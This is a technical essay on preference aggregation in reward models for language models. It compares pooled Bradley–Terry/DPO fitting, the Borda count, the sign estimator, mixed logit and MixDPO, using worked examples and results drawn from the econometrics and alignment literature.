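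Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a voting rule called a maximal lottery. The rule assigns each answer a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat this one in a majority vote on average. If one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it. A language model trained towards this goal answered "blue" almost every time, with or without green.

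Maximal lotteries ignore exact copies, but according to Halpern and colleagues, approximate clones can change them however close the copy is. For example, if three answers beat each other in a cycle and a bare majority prefers a copy of one to the original, the copy takes all of the original's probability. This seems fairly harmless, since the two answers are nearly identical. A more serious drawback is that when one answer beats all the others, the size of its majorities doesn't matter. An answer that 51% of people slightly prefer to every alternative gets all the probability, even if the other 49% strongly dislike it.

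## What a pooled reward model estimates when people disagree

A pooled reward model, which treats everyone's comparisons as if they came from one person, can also side with a lukewarm majority against a minority that cares a great deal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example with two types of annotator. Answer A is worth 1 to 70% of people and –3 to the other 30%, while answer B is worth 0 to everyone. The average utility of A is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (–3) = –0.2, so B is better on average. (This assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy, since choices reveal only utility divided by noise.) But the share of people who choose A is

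$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-3) = 0.512 + 0.014 = 0.526$$

The only score that reproduces this share is log(0.526/0.474), or +0.10, so RLHF would train the language model to write A more often.

If the minority's utility falls from –3 to –10, average utility drops to –2.3, but A still wins 51.2% of comparisons and gets a reward of +0.05. Minority members already chose B 95% of the time, so their choices could shift only slightly further toward B, and the reward stays positive however bad A becomes for them.

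The pooled model also gets the sign wrong at splits other than 70–30. When the minority's utility is –3, this happens if the majority makes up 66% to 75% of the population. When the minority's utility is –10, the range widens to 68% to 91%.

### Why averaging choices differs from averaging utilities

Pooled data give the average of people's logistic curves, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(V)]$. Recovering average utility would require the logistic function of the average, $\sigma(\mathbb{E}[V])$. In the first example, these are 52.6% and 45.0%. They differ because the logistic curve flattens at both ends, so a strong dislike changes a person's choices only slightly more than a moderate one.

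Near the middle, the curve is almost a straight line, $\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$, and the problem nearly disappears:

| Utility of A for 70% | Utility of A for 30% | Average utility | Share choosing A | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | –3 | –0.2 | 52.6% | +0.10 |
| 1 | –10 | –2.3 | 51.2% | +0.05 |
| 0.1 | –0.3 | –0.02 | 49.5% | –0.02 |

The last row describes the same people as the first, but with ten times as much noise. The added noise helps because it makes the shares reflect how strongly people feel. Someone who barely cares now chooses almost at random, while someone who cares three times as much has a choice probability three times as far from 50%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which doubling the noise changes DPO's ranking of two answers from wrong to correct.

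With more than two answers, the average of several logistic curves usually doesn't fit any single set of scores. Suppose A is one step more detailed than B, and B is one step more detailed than C. Half of annotators value each step at 3, and the other half don't care about detail. Then A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C equally often. From those rates, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C 88% of the time, but the true figure is 75%, because the indifferent half still splits evenly. Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of Bradley–Terry models.

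### The older finding about shrunken coefficients

Econometricians knew by the 1980s that differences between people bias a logit. Leaving a variable out of a logit shrinks the other coefficients, even if it is unrelated to the remaining variables, because the omitted variable adds to the noise. The same omission would not bias the other coefficients in a linear regression. In 1985, Adonis Yatchew and Zvi Griliches derived the result that the coefficients shrink for choices between two options.

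The bias may not matter for forecasts. In *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, Cramer (2007) found in simulations that the bias shrinks the coefficients towards zero but doesn't carry over to the estimated effects on outcomes. A smaller coefficient with more noise gives the same estimate of, for example, how many more people would take the bus if fares were lower.

Marketing researchers found the bias in data on what households buy. Jones and Landwehr (1988), in *Removing Heterogeneity Bias from Logit Model Estimation*, extended Chamberlain's conditional method to eliminate it, which also improved the model's fit. Chintagunta, Jain and Vilcassim (1991), in *Investigating heterogeneity in brand preferences in logit models for panel data*, warned that ignoring differences between households gives biased and inconsistent estimates of how marketing affects brand choice. Jain, Vilcassim and Chintagunta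 (1994), in *A random-coefficients logit brand choice model applied to panel data*, let households differ in their responses to marketing as well as in their brand preferences, and found that ignoring these differences made the estimated effects of marketing too small.

If every coefficient shrank by the same factor, a reward model would lose little, since engineers tune the KL coefficient anyway. But differences in taste shrink some coefficients more than others. The probit model gives a simple formula. If taste coefficients are normally distributed over people with mean $\bar\beta$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and two answers differ in their features by $x$, the share of people who choose the first answer is

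$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x'\bar\beta}{\sqrt{1 + x'\Sigma x}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose people value accuracy and length at 1 on average. They all agree about accuracy, but their tastes for length have a standard deviation of 2. A one-unit advantage in accuracy wins 84% of comparisons, and a one-unit advantage in length wins 67%. A pooled model fitted to these comparisons would give length less than half the weight of accuracy, although people value them equally on average.

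### Whose tastes count for more

Aouad and colleagues work out what the pooled logit estimates in such cases. They begin with the logit's first-order condition. Let $X$ be the difference in features between two answers. With unlimited data, the pooled estimate $\hat\beta$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(X'\hat\beta)\,X] = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(X'\beta)\,X]$$

where the average on the right is over people as well as pairs of answers. If $X$ is normally distributed with mean zero, a standard result called Stein's lemma simplifies both sides, and what remains is

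$$\hat\beta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_\beta[w(\beta)\,\beta], \qquad w(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_X[\sigma'(X'\beta)] = \mathbb{E}_X[p(1-p)]$$

where $p$ is the probability that a person with tastes $\beta$ chooses the first answer. The pooled model therefore estimates a weighted average of people's tastes, in which each person's weight is the variance of their choices. On a given pair, someone who chooses either answer half the time contributes 0.25 to her weight, while someone who picks the same answer 95% of the time contributes 0.05.

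For example, suppose half the annotators put a weight of 2 on accuracy and –1 on jokes, and the other half put 0 on accuracy and 1 on jokes. The average weights are 1 on accuracy and 0 on jokes. But the first group has stronger tastes, so it chooses more consistently. If the differences in accuracy and jokes between answers are independent standard normal variables, $w$ is 0.14 for the first group and 0.21 for the second. The pooled model's weight on jokes is then 0.23 times its weight on accuracy. If one answer is more accurate by 0.2 and another is funnier by 1, the model scores the funnier one higher, although 54% of annotators choose the more accurate one.

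The people who care most still influence the pooled model, even in the limit where Aouad and colleagues say it ignores them. For very strong tastes, $w(\beta)$ falls in inverse proportion to their strength, so a person's pull on the estimate, $w(\beta)\,\beta$, levels off instead of vanishing. With standard normal features, this pull is 0.21 for a person whose tastes have a strength of 1 and never exceeds 0.40, so a person with a strength of 100 has only about twice as much influence. The minority also affects the estimate in the two-type example, where A's reward is 0.05 but would be 1 if the model ignored the minority.

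### The Borda count

The second account of the pooled model comes from voting theory and doesn't depend on how features are distributed. With a separate score for each answer, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate, as the example with a copied answer showed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identify this win rate as the Borda count, a voting rule that bears the name of the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda:

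$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{\text{number of answers}} \sum_b \Pr(a \succ b)$$

where an answer ties with itself. They prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, one answer gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. The proof again relies on the first-order condition, which makes the model match each answer's number of wins. (A small penalty on large scores, which they include to guarantee a solution, doesn't change the ranking.) Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO, and to data in which some answers appear more often than others.

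In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, people always choose the answer they like better, without noise:

| Answer | Utility for 60% of people | For 30% | For 10% | Average utility | Borda count | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

A has the highest average utility by far, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. The pooled model still puts B first, because B beats C 90% of the time. The ranking would be the same if A's utility to the people who like it were 1,000 instead of 10. When people choose without noise, the Borda count replaces each person's utility for an answer with its position in her ranking, so it doesn't reflect how much she prefers her favourite.

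Voters can manipulate the Borda count, and annotators could do the same to a reward model. If the 60% who love A claimed to like B least, B would win only 30% of its comparisons with C. Its Borda count would fall to 0.40, and A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and average utility rank answers the same way if people's departures from average utility are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. The same-distribution condition would require people to disagree about a recipe as much as about an answer on abortion.

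Even when the ranking is wrong, the error can be small. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of people strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones. Short and long summaries each have an average utility of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, yet DPO ranks medium ones highest. Medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons, so their fitted reward is only 0.013 higher. With a moderate KL penalty, the trained model would write all three about equally often.

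### Pooling helpfulness with harmlessness

Annotators can also disagree because they received different instructions. Half of the comparisons in a well-known dataset from the AI company Anthropic come from people who judged which answer was more helpful. The other half come from people who judged which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

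| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model falls between the other two. This is consistent with the Borda result but is only a weak test of it, since almost any way of combining the two objectives would give a model in between.

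Their proposed remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores. One version predicts a mean and a variance, which is Thurstone's model with a separate variance for each answer. For this version, the share of variation in scores that the text explains was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. Engineers can therefore treat a low value as a warning that they are pooling people who disagree. Another version predicts the probability of each of several possible scores. When the team ranked answers by the bottom 1% of this distribution instead of its mean, the rate of harmful choices fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, and agreement about helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. But this rule penalises any answer that divides people, including one that is vital to a few of them.

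### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose changing the loss instead. Their sign estimator picks the reward function that minimises

$$-\,\text{average of } \mathrm{sign}\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where the sign is +1 if the reward model scores the preferred answer higher and –1 if it scores it lower. The loss counts how many comparisons the model gets right and ignores the margin. With enough data, the best reward function is therefore one that sides with the majority on every pair, if such a function exists.

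Majority choice ranks answers by average utility if tastes are symmetric. Let $t$ be the average of the first answer's utility minus the second's, and $e$ a person's departure from that average. Symmetry means that $e$ and $-e$ are equally common. Suppose $t = 0$. For every person who chooses the first answer with probability $\sigma(e)$, another chooses it with probability $\sigma(-e)$, and these sum to 1, so the population splits evenly. Raising $t$ makes everyone more likely to choose the first answer, so a majority chooses it exactly when $t$ is positive.

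This argument needs symmetry in the difference between two answers. For general utility functions, the paper assumes only symmetry for each answer separately, which isn't quite enough. For example, three equal groups could have departures of 1, 0 and –1 for one answer and 0, –1 and 1 for the other. Each set is symmetric, but the differences are 1, 1 and –2. The average difference is zero, yet 53% of people choose the first answer.

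Symmetry holds in the Gaussian mixed logit, where taste coefficients follow a normal distribution over people, because any weighted sum of these normal variables is symmetric around its mean. It also holds in the example with accuracy and jokes, because the two groups are mirror images around the average. In that example, a majority always chooses the more accurate answer, however many jokes the other one has, so the sign estimator correctly gives jokes no weight. Symmetry fails for the lognormal distributions that economists often use to describe how much people mind costs, where nearly everyone minds a little and a few people mind a great deal.

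If utility is a weighted sum of fixed features, the sign estimator recovers the direction of the average taste coefficients but not their overall size. That is enough for RLHF, since the KL coefficient sets the size. For more flexible utility functions, the estimator recovers only the order of the answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between their utilities.

The sign estimator also converges slowly. If the estimated direction is off by a small angle $a$, it predicts the wrong majority for a share of pairs proportional to $a$. The majorities in these pairs are narrow, with margins also proportional to $a$, so the expected loss rises by only about $a^2$. With $n$ comparisons, the random error in measuring that rise is about $\sqrt{a/n}$. The data can't rule out the wrong direction until $a^2$ exceeds this error, which happens when $a$ is about $n^{-1/3}$. Halving the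 error in the estimated direction therefore takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary logit when its assumptions hold.

The sign estimator is known in econometrics as Manski's maximum score estimator. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) explains the older theory. Manski required only that the noise have a median of zero for each pair, and let its distribution differ from pair to pair. Symmetric differences in taste plus symmetric noise satisfy this condition. Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard established the cube-root rate of convergence in 1990, and in 1992 Joel Horowitz showed that smoothing the step in the loss gives a faster rate. Aouad and colleagues add the connection to average utility and a bound on the error for a finite number of comparisons.

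They also smooth the sign loss, which is flat almost everywhere and so has no slope for a training algorithm to follow. They replace $\mathrm{sign}(t)$ with $2\sigma(kt) - 1$ and raise $k$ during training to sharpen the curve. Engineers usually make such a loss tractable by substituting the logistic loss, but here that would bring back the pooled logit. Kallus similarly points out that using the logistic loss in the maximum score method for language models gives DPO.

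### A test on simulated people

Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 simulated personas and 43,834 pairs of responses from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's dataset. Each persona came from a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The team gave a summary of those answers to a language model, GPT-4o mini, and asked for the probability that the person would prefer one response to the other. They then fitted a utility function to each persona's probabilities, using 2,880 features from another language model. The estimator's target was the average of the 200 fitted functions. To make training data, they drew personas at random and simulated their choices.

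With 200,000 choices, the pooled logit's estimate was 63 degrees from the target, and the sign estimator's was 42 degrees from it. The pooled logit's ranking of the two answers differed from the target's in 11.6% of pairs, and the sign estimator's differed in 8.2%.

The disagreement rates are easier to interpret than the angles. If features varied equally in all directions, an angle of 63 degrees would produce disagreement on 35% of pairs. The actual rate was a third of that, so much of the angular error must lie in directions along which real answers differ little.

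The team also made the personas more different from each other, by increasing the variance of their tastes:

| Variance of tastes | Angle, pooled logit | Angle, sign estimator | Disagreement, pooled logit | Disagreement, sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63° | 42° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times | 66° | 43° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times | 71° | 47° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times | 74° | 50° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

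Quadrupling the variance increases the sign estimator's advantage in disagreement from 3.4 to 7 percentage points, as the theory predicts. But it adds only 3 degrees to the pooled logit's error, which suggests that much of the original 63 degrees has another cause. Estimating 2,880 coefficients from noisy choices is hard even if everyone agrees. A run with identical personas would show how much of the error comes from differences in taste.

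A third method sorted annotators into groups and fitted a separate reward model to each. Unlike the sign estimator, it used data on which choices came from the same person. With two groups it beat the pooled logit but not the sign estimator, and with three or five it did worse than with two. Each simulated annotator made only five choices, which is little evidence for sorting people into groups.

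All the labels in this experiment are a language model's guesses about people. In earlier work with the same personas, language models predicted people's answers to held-out survey questions with about 88% accuracy, but predicting which chatbot answer someone would like is a different task. A 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, in which the method predicted choices more accurately than the standard method and several methods that model separate groups. Those tests don't settle whether it recovers average utility, because it is trained to predict as many choices correctly as possible.

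Real choices have produced a much smaller bias in at least one case. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, used an experiment in which 98 people chose between a smaller payment today and $10 later. As the data grew, the pooled logit's error levelled off between 6 and 7 degrees. There were only two features, the amount and the delay, so this is weak evidence about reward models with thousands of features.

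### When the majority is wrong about the average

The sign estimator doesn't fix the two-type example that introduces the paper. A wins 52.6% of comparisons, so the estimator, like the pooled logit, scores A above B. Symmetry fails because the average utility difference (A minus B) is –0.2, with 70% of people 1.2 above it and 30% 2.8 below it. No one could detect this asymmetry from the choices, since symmetric tastes could also produce a single share of 52.6%. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons.

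When each answer has its own score, the sign estimator is a voting rule. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, it picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes, which is Kemeny's rule. Switching from the pooled logit to the sign estimator replaces the Borda count with a rule that responds to majorities. The switch can help even without symmetry. The sign estimator correctly puts A first in the example with three answers, and it still puts medium ones first in the example with summaries.

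Symmetry is least plausible when an answer matters a lot to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college and could mention Pell Grants, US federal aid for students from low-income families. Suppose this information has a utility of –1 for the 80% of users who don't need it and 10 for the 20% who do. Its average utility is 1.2, but 42% of users would choose an answer that includes it. A chatbot trained with either the pooled logit or the sign estimator would learn to leave it out.

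## Mixed logit: tastes as a distribution

If developers knew how utilities vary across users, they could calculate that advice about Pell Grants is worth including. Economists usually estimate such a distribution with the mixed logit. Each person still chooses according to a conditional logit, but the taste coefficients $\beta$ vary from person to person, following a mixing distribution with density $f(\beta)$. The analyst doesn't know any individual's coefficients, so the model averages the logit probability over all of them:

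$$P_i = \int \frac{e^{\beta' z_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta' z_k}}\, f(\beta)\, d\beta$$

Here $z_i$ lists the features of option $i$. The analyst estimates the parameters of $f$, such as the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient, instead of a single $\beta$. If every standard deviation is zero, the model reduces to the conditional logit. If $\beta$ can take only a few values, the mixed logit is a latent class model.

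*Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) traces mixed logit to two 1980 papers about cars. Boyd and Mellman studied fuel economy standards, and Cardell and Dunbar studied the effects of making cars smaller. According to *Mixed Logit* (Train, 2012), the model removes three restrictions of the ordinary logit: identical tastes, rigid substitution between options, and no link between one person's successive choices.

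### Who switches to a new option

Suppose a chatbot offers a short answer and a long one. The extra utility people get from the long answer is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, so each answer gets half the choices. Now add a second long answer that everyone values as much as the first. An ordinary logit predicts that each answer gets a third of the choices. The mixed logit predicts 42% for the short answer and 29% for each long one. The second long answer takes 21 percentage points from the first and only 8 from the short one.

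Each person's choices still satisfy IIA. But most people who chose the first long answer like length, so they are also the most likely to choose the second. With a standard deviation of 10, the short answer's share is 47%, close to the 50% it would be if the two long answers counted as one.

Mixing also helps when annotators see only pairs. In the earlier example, annotators strongly preferred an answer without a typo to the same answer with it, but the typo hardly affected the answer's chances against one that took a different approach. Bradley–Terry scores couldn't fit both results. A mixed logit can, if correcting the typo adds 2.9 to everyone's utility and the taste for one approach over the other has a standard deviation of about 117. Nearly everyone then prefers one approach so strongly that a typo doesn't change their choice.

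Brownstone and Train (1999), in *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns*, used the model to forecast demand for electric and other alternative vehicles. McFadden and Train worked with the same survey, in which 4,654 people each chose among six hypothetical vehicles. Some of the estimates were:

| Feature | Ordinary logit | Mixed logit, mean | Mixed logit, standard deviation |
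|---|---|---|---|
| Price, divided by log income | –0.185 | –0.264 | fixed at 0 |
| Range | 0.350 | 0.517 | fixed at 0 |
| Luggage space | 0.501 | 1.702 | 5.994 |

The coefficients on price and range grow by 43% and 48% from the ordinary logit to the mixed logit, while the one on luggage space more than triples. Relative to price, the ordinary logit therefore gave luggage space less than half its average weight in the mixed logit, because people seemed to disagree about it. The same uneven shrinkage affects pooled reward models.

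### Estimation by simulation

The integral usually has no exact formula, so a computer approximates it with random draws:

1. Draw some random numbers $\xi$ from a standard normal distribution, and turn each into a taste coefficient by multiplying it by the current standard deviation and adding the current mean.
2. For each coefficient, compute the logit probability of the choice the person made.
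3. Average these probabilities.
4. Take the logarithm of the average and add it up over all choices. Then adjust the means and standard deviations to raise the total, and repeat with the same $\xi$.

In the example with three answers, suppose four draws give tastes for length of –4.1, –1.0, 0.6 and 3.2. People with these tastes would choose the short answer with probabilities of 0.97, 0.58, 0.22 and 0.02. The average is 0.44, close to the exact value of 0.42.

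The computer has to reuse the same $\xi$ because fresh draws would make the likelihood change at random and hide the effect of a small change in the parameters. It also needs many draws. The simulated probability is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equal overestimate raises it. In the example, this error is roughly 0.1 per choice with four draws and 0.0015 with 250, the number used in the vehicle study. McFadden and Train note that in theory the number of draws has to grow faster than the square root of the sample size, and that in practice it should be considerably larger than that.

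They also provide a test of whether mixing is necessary. It uses only the ordinary logit, but it can easily miss real differences in taste. In one of their simulations with 1,000 choices, half the people had a coefficient of 1.5 on a feature and the other half had –0.5. The test detected this difference in only 8% of samples, compared with a false alarm rate of about 5%.

### Choosing the mixing distribution

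Analysts most often assume that coefficients are normally distributed. A normal distribution always implies that some people like a feature and others dislike it, which makes sense for the length of an answer but less for features that nobody dislikes. The vehicle estimates imply that 39% of buyers would prefer less luggage space. McFadden and Train suspect that standard deviations this large reflect unmeasured similarities between vehicles as well as differences in taste.

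A lognormal distribution keeps a coefficient on one side of zero, so everyone dislikes paying. But it also includes people who hardly mind paying, and dividing by their tiny price coefficients gives enormous valuations. If the earlier commuters, who would pay $12 to save an hour, had a lognormal dislike of cost with a standard deviation of 2 on the log scale, the median would still be $12, but the mean would be $89. *A new shifted log-normal distribution for mitigating ‘exploding’ implicit prices* proposes moving the distribution away from zero. In tests on ten surveys, this shifted distribution gave mean valuations up to 99% lower than the usual lognormal. The data evidently provide little information about the mean if one assumption about the tail can change it that much.

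### Linking a person's choices

Many datasets contain several choices by each person. If her tastes stay the same throughout, the likelihood of her choices is

$$L_n = \int \Big[\prod_t P_{nt}(\beta)\Big] f(\beta)\,d\beta$$

where $P_{nt}(\beta)$ is the probability of her $t$-th choice if her coefficients are $\beta$. The product is inside the integral because the same tastes govern all her choices. An analyst who ignored who made each choice would integrate each probability separately and then multiply the results.

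*Model fit vs prediction performance* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2026) illustrates the difference with two equally common types of people. One type chooses the first of two options 90% of the time, and the other chooses it 10% of the time. For a single choice, the mixed logit predicts a 50% chance of the first option, as does a model in which everyone is indifferent. But the mixed logit predicts an 82% chance that a person will choose the same option twice in a row, compared with 50% under indifference. Linking choices made by the same person can therefore reveal disagreement that doesn't show up in single choices.

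### What the McFadden–Train theorem promises

The mixed logit owes much of its reputation to a theorem in McFadden and Train's paper. It applies to any random utility model that meets these conditions:

- People choose among a limited number of options, no two of which look identical to the analyst.
- The recorded features of options and people stay within fixed bounds.
- Utility is a bounded and continuous function of everything that affects it, recorded or not, so small changes in these factors have small effects.
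- Exact ties have zero probability.

For any tolerance, however small, there is then a mixed logit whose choice probabilities are all within that tolerance of the true ones.

The proof approximates the utility function with a polynomial. Each term is the product of a part the analyst records and a part she doesn't. The recorded parts become the features $z$, and the unrecorded parts become the random coefficients $\beta$. Adding Gumbel noise too small to change many choices turns the result into a mixed logit.

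The theorem shows that any random utility model can be approximated by some mixed logit, with whatever features and mixing distribution the approximation requires. McFadden and Train acknowledge that it doesn't help an analyst choose the features or the distribution, and doesn't guarantee that she can estimate the parameters.

If the features are fixed in advance, the approximation can fail. Suppose the only feature is length, and annotators rank a short, a medium and a long answer. Half rank the medium answer first, and the other half rank it last. If utility is a coefficient times length, plus a constant for each answer that everyone shares, no mixing distribution can reproduce this. A large positive constant for the medium answer makes it the favourite of everyone without a strong taste for length, and a large negative one makes it their least favourite, but the constant must be the same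 for both halves. Adding the square of length as a second feature, with its own random coefficient, solves the problem.

*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) proves that a mixed logit generally needs at least as many features as options, minus one, to approximate every random utility model across different sets of options. The paper applies this result to four products, described by two features, in data on DVD sales. The model has difficulty approximating half of the 24 possible rankings and can't predict much switching between certain products. A shop that relied on it to decide which DVD to stop selling could choose the wrong one.

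Reward models have thousands of features, so they easily meet this condition for a handful of answers. The mixing distribution is difficult to estimate, however. With the 2,048 features that Liu and colleagues used on PRISM, a normal mixing distribution has about 2.1 million variances and covariances, but they had only 42,306 comparisons.

Even a perfect approximation might not reveal people's tastes, because the theorem concerns only choice probabilities, and different distributions of tastes can sometimes produce the same probabilities. McFadden and Train say that an analyst can interpret the random coefficients as differences in taste or treat the model simply as a flexible approximation. A flexible approximation is enough to forecast bus ridership, but calculating average utility requires interpreting the coefficients as differences in taste.

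### MixDPO

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, cite this theorem in adapting mixed logit to language models. Their starting point is that annotators may agree on which answer is better but differ in how strongly they prefer it. In DPO, the difference in utility between two answers is a fixed number $\lambda$, usually 0.1, times $\Delta$, the difference in how much training has raised their log-probabilities. MixDPO makes $\lambda$ random:

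$$\text{loss} = -\,\text{average of } \log \mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\big[\sigma(\lambda \Delta)\big]$$

The method learns the distribution of $\lambda$ while training the language model. One version uses a lognormal distribution and approximates the expectation with 16 draws per update. The other uses a gamma distribution, which is also always positive and gives an exact formula, computed as a long sum. Training takes about 2% longer than DPO with the lognormal version and 10% longer with the gamma. Imai and colleagues describe the lognormal version's gradients as unbiased, but they aren't quite, because the loss takes the logarithm of a simulated average. The bias is probably small when the spread in $\lambda$ is modest.

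They trained two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, on about 55,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. PRISM and Community Alignment come from large and varied groups of annotators, while the Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness comes from about 115 people. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training, on 425 prompts. The trained models won this often:

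| Dataset and language model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic, Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic, Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The paper's headline result is that the gamma version gains 11.2 percentage points over DPO on PRISM with Pythia, but its appendix reports a gain of only 5.3 points in the same setting, from 58.7% for DPO to 64.0% for the gamma version. DPO's win rate differs by 7.6 points between the two sets of results, which makes the smaller gains in the table hard to trust.

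The appendix also includes runs in which $\lambda$ was random but its distribution was fixed rather than learned. On PRISM with Pythia, the lognormal version won 63.5% of the time with the fixed distribution and 61.0% with the learned one, so its gain did not come from learning how preference strength varies. The gamma version did need the learned distribution.

Imai and colleagues argue that MixDPO behaves like DPO when preferences are homogeneous, and they treat the Anthropic dataset as the relatively homogeneous case. Yet the gamma version did 11 and 17 points worse than DPO on that dataset. The lognormal version did better overall, matching or beating DPO in all six rows of the table, though not in every setting in the appendix.

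### What varies in MixDPO

MixDPO is a mixed logit in a narrow sense, with one random coefficient on one feature, the difference in score. The consequences below are not in the paper, but they follow from its loss function.

Since $\lambda$ is always positive, everyone in the model agrees on which answer is better. Whatever the distribution of $\lambda$, the predicted probability $\mathbb{E}_\lambda[\sigma(\lambda\Delta)]$ rises with $\Delta$ and is above 50% whenever $\Delta$ is positive. MixDPO draws $\lambda$ separately for each comparison, without using the annotator's identity, so taking the expectation only replaces the logistic function with another S-shaped curve.

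A random $\lambda$ can fit the earlier example in which half of annotators valued detail and the other half didn't care, because nobody disliked detail. It can't fit the three groups of annotators whose majorities preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In MixDPO, this would require X to score above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, which is impossible. A mixed logit with random tastes for each answer can reproduce the cycle.

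MixDPO also gets the sign wrong in the example where 70% of people value A at 1 and the rest value it at –3. A wins 52.6% of comparisons, so the fitted $\Delta$ must be positive, as it is in the pooled logit.

When one answer scores much higher than the other, the new curve allows for more mistakes than the logistic function, as the Cauchy model does. For example, if $\lambda$ follows the gamma distribution that MixDPO starts from, rescaled to average 1, annotators choose the worse answer 6% of the time at a score difference of 5, compared with 0.7% under the logistic function.

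This changes how much each comparison influences training, which depends on the slope of its loss. When two answers score equally, the slope is 0.5 with either curve. When the annotator chose an answer that scores 5 lower, the slope is 0.99 with the logistic function but only 0.27 with the gamma curve. MixDPO therefore largely discounts choices that contradict the scores. That should help if the choices are mistakes, which might explain some of its gains. But a minority with opposite tastes would produce the same kind of comparisons, and MixDPO would discount those too.

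Imai and colleagues also propose the variance of $\lambda$ as a measure of how much preferences differ within a dataset. But choices don't determine the unit of utility. Halving every $\lambda$ and doubling every $\Delta$ divides the variance by four without changing the loss. Both the mean and the variance of $\lambda$ were lower on the Anthropic data than on the other datasets, so the low variance may partly reflect a change of unit. The standard deviation divided by the mean would not depend on the unit.

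A related problem affects their finding that MixDPO widened the gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers on PRISM, including for small demographic groups. A smaller $\lambda$ requires a larger gap to fit the same choices. Fitting a 73% preference takes a $\Delta$ of 10 when $\lambda = 0.1$ and 20 when $\lambda = 0.05$.

Imai and colleagues acknowledge their model's main restriction, which is that it describes how strongly people respond to a shared notion of quality but not how they disagree about what quality consists of. For pluralistic alignment, which aims to reflect people's differing values, that disagreement is arguably more important than differences in how strongly people respond.

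### Why mixed logits fit better than they predict

A mixed logit that does allow tastes to differ in direction almost always fits linked choices much better than an ordinary logit. Several studies have found that it then predicts new choices no better, and Hess and van Cranenburgh set out to explain why. One of their datasets records 11,022 trips by 373 people, whose phones tracked whether they went by car, bus, rail, taxi, bicycle or on foot. They fitted the models to four fifths of the people, setting aside each person's last four trips, and tested them on those trips and on the remaining fifth. They did this five times, so that everyone was left out once, and averaged the results:

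| | Ordinary logit | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, with each person's choices linked | –3,236 | –2,251 |
| Log-likelihood of the same choices, one at a time | –3,236 | –3,365 |
| Average probability given to the actual choice: | | |
| – new people | 0.778 | 0.739 |
| – known people, ignoring their past trips | 0.774 | 0.735 |
| – known people, using their past trips | 0.774 | 0.857 |

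The mixed logit's 986-point advantage comes entirely from predicting that people will repeat their past choices. It does worse than the ordinary logit at predicting the choices of a new person, whose habits are unknown. But observing three of that person's trips is enough to raise the probability it gives to their next choice from 0.725 to 0.815.

The mixed logit gains little with strangers because it has no record of their choices. Hess and van Cranenburgh attribute its doing worse than the ordinary logit to repetition that doesn't come from stable tastes. Someone who takes the bus to work, for example, usually takes it home. The mixed logit can account for this only by estimating a wider spread of tastes. The estimated standard deviation of the taste for buses was 2.7 when the model linked each person's choices and 0.02 when it treated each choice separately. With two trips per person,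 the mixed logit predicted strangers' choices slightly better than the ordinary logit, but with five or more it did worse. This disadvantage disappeared when the team simulated people whose tastes followed the model.

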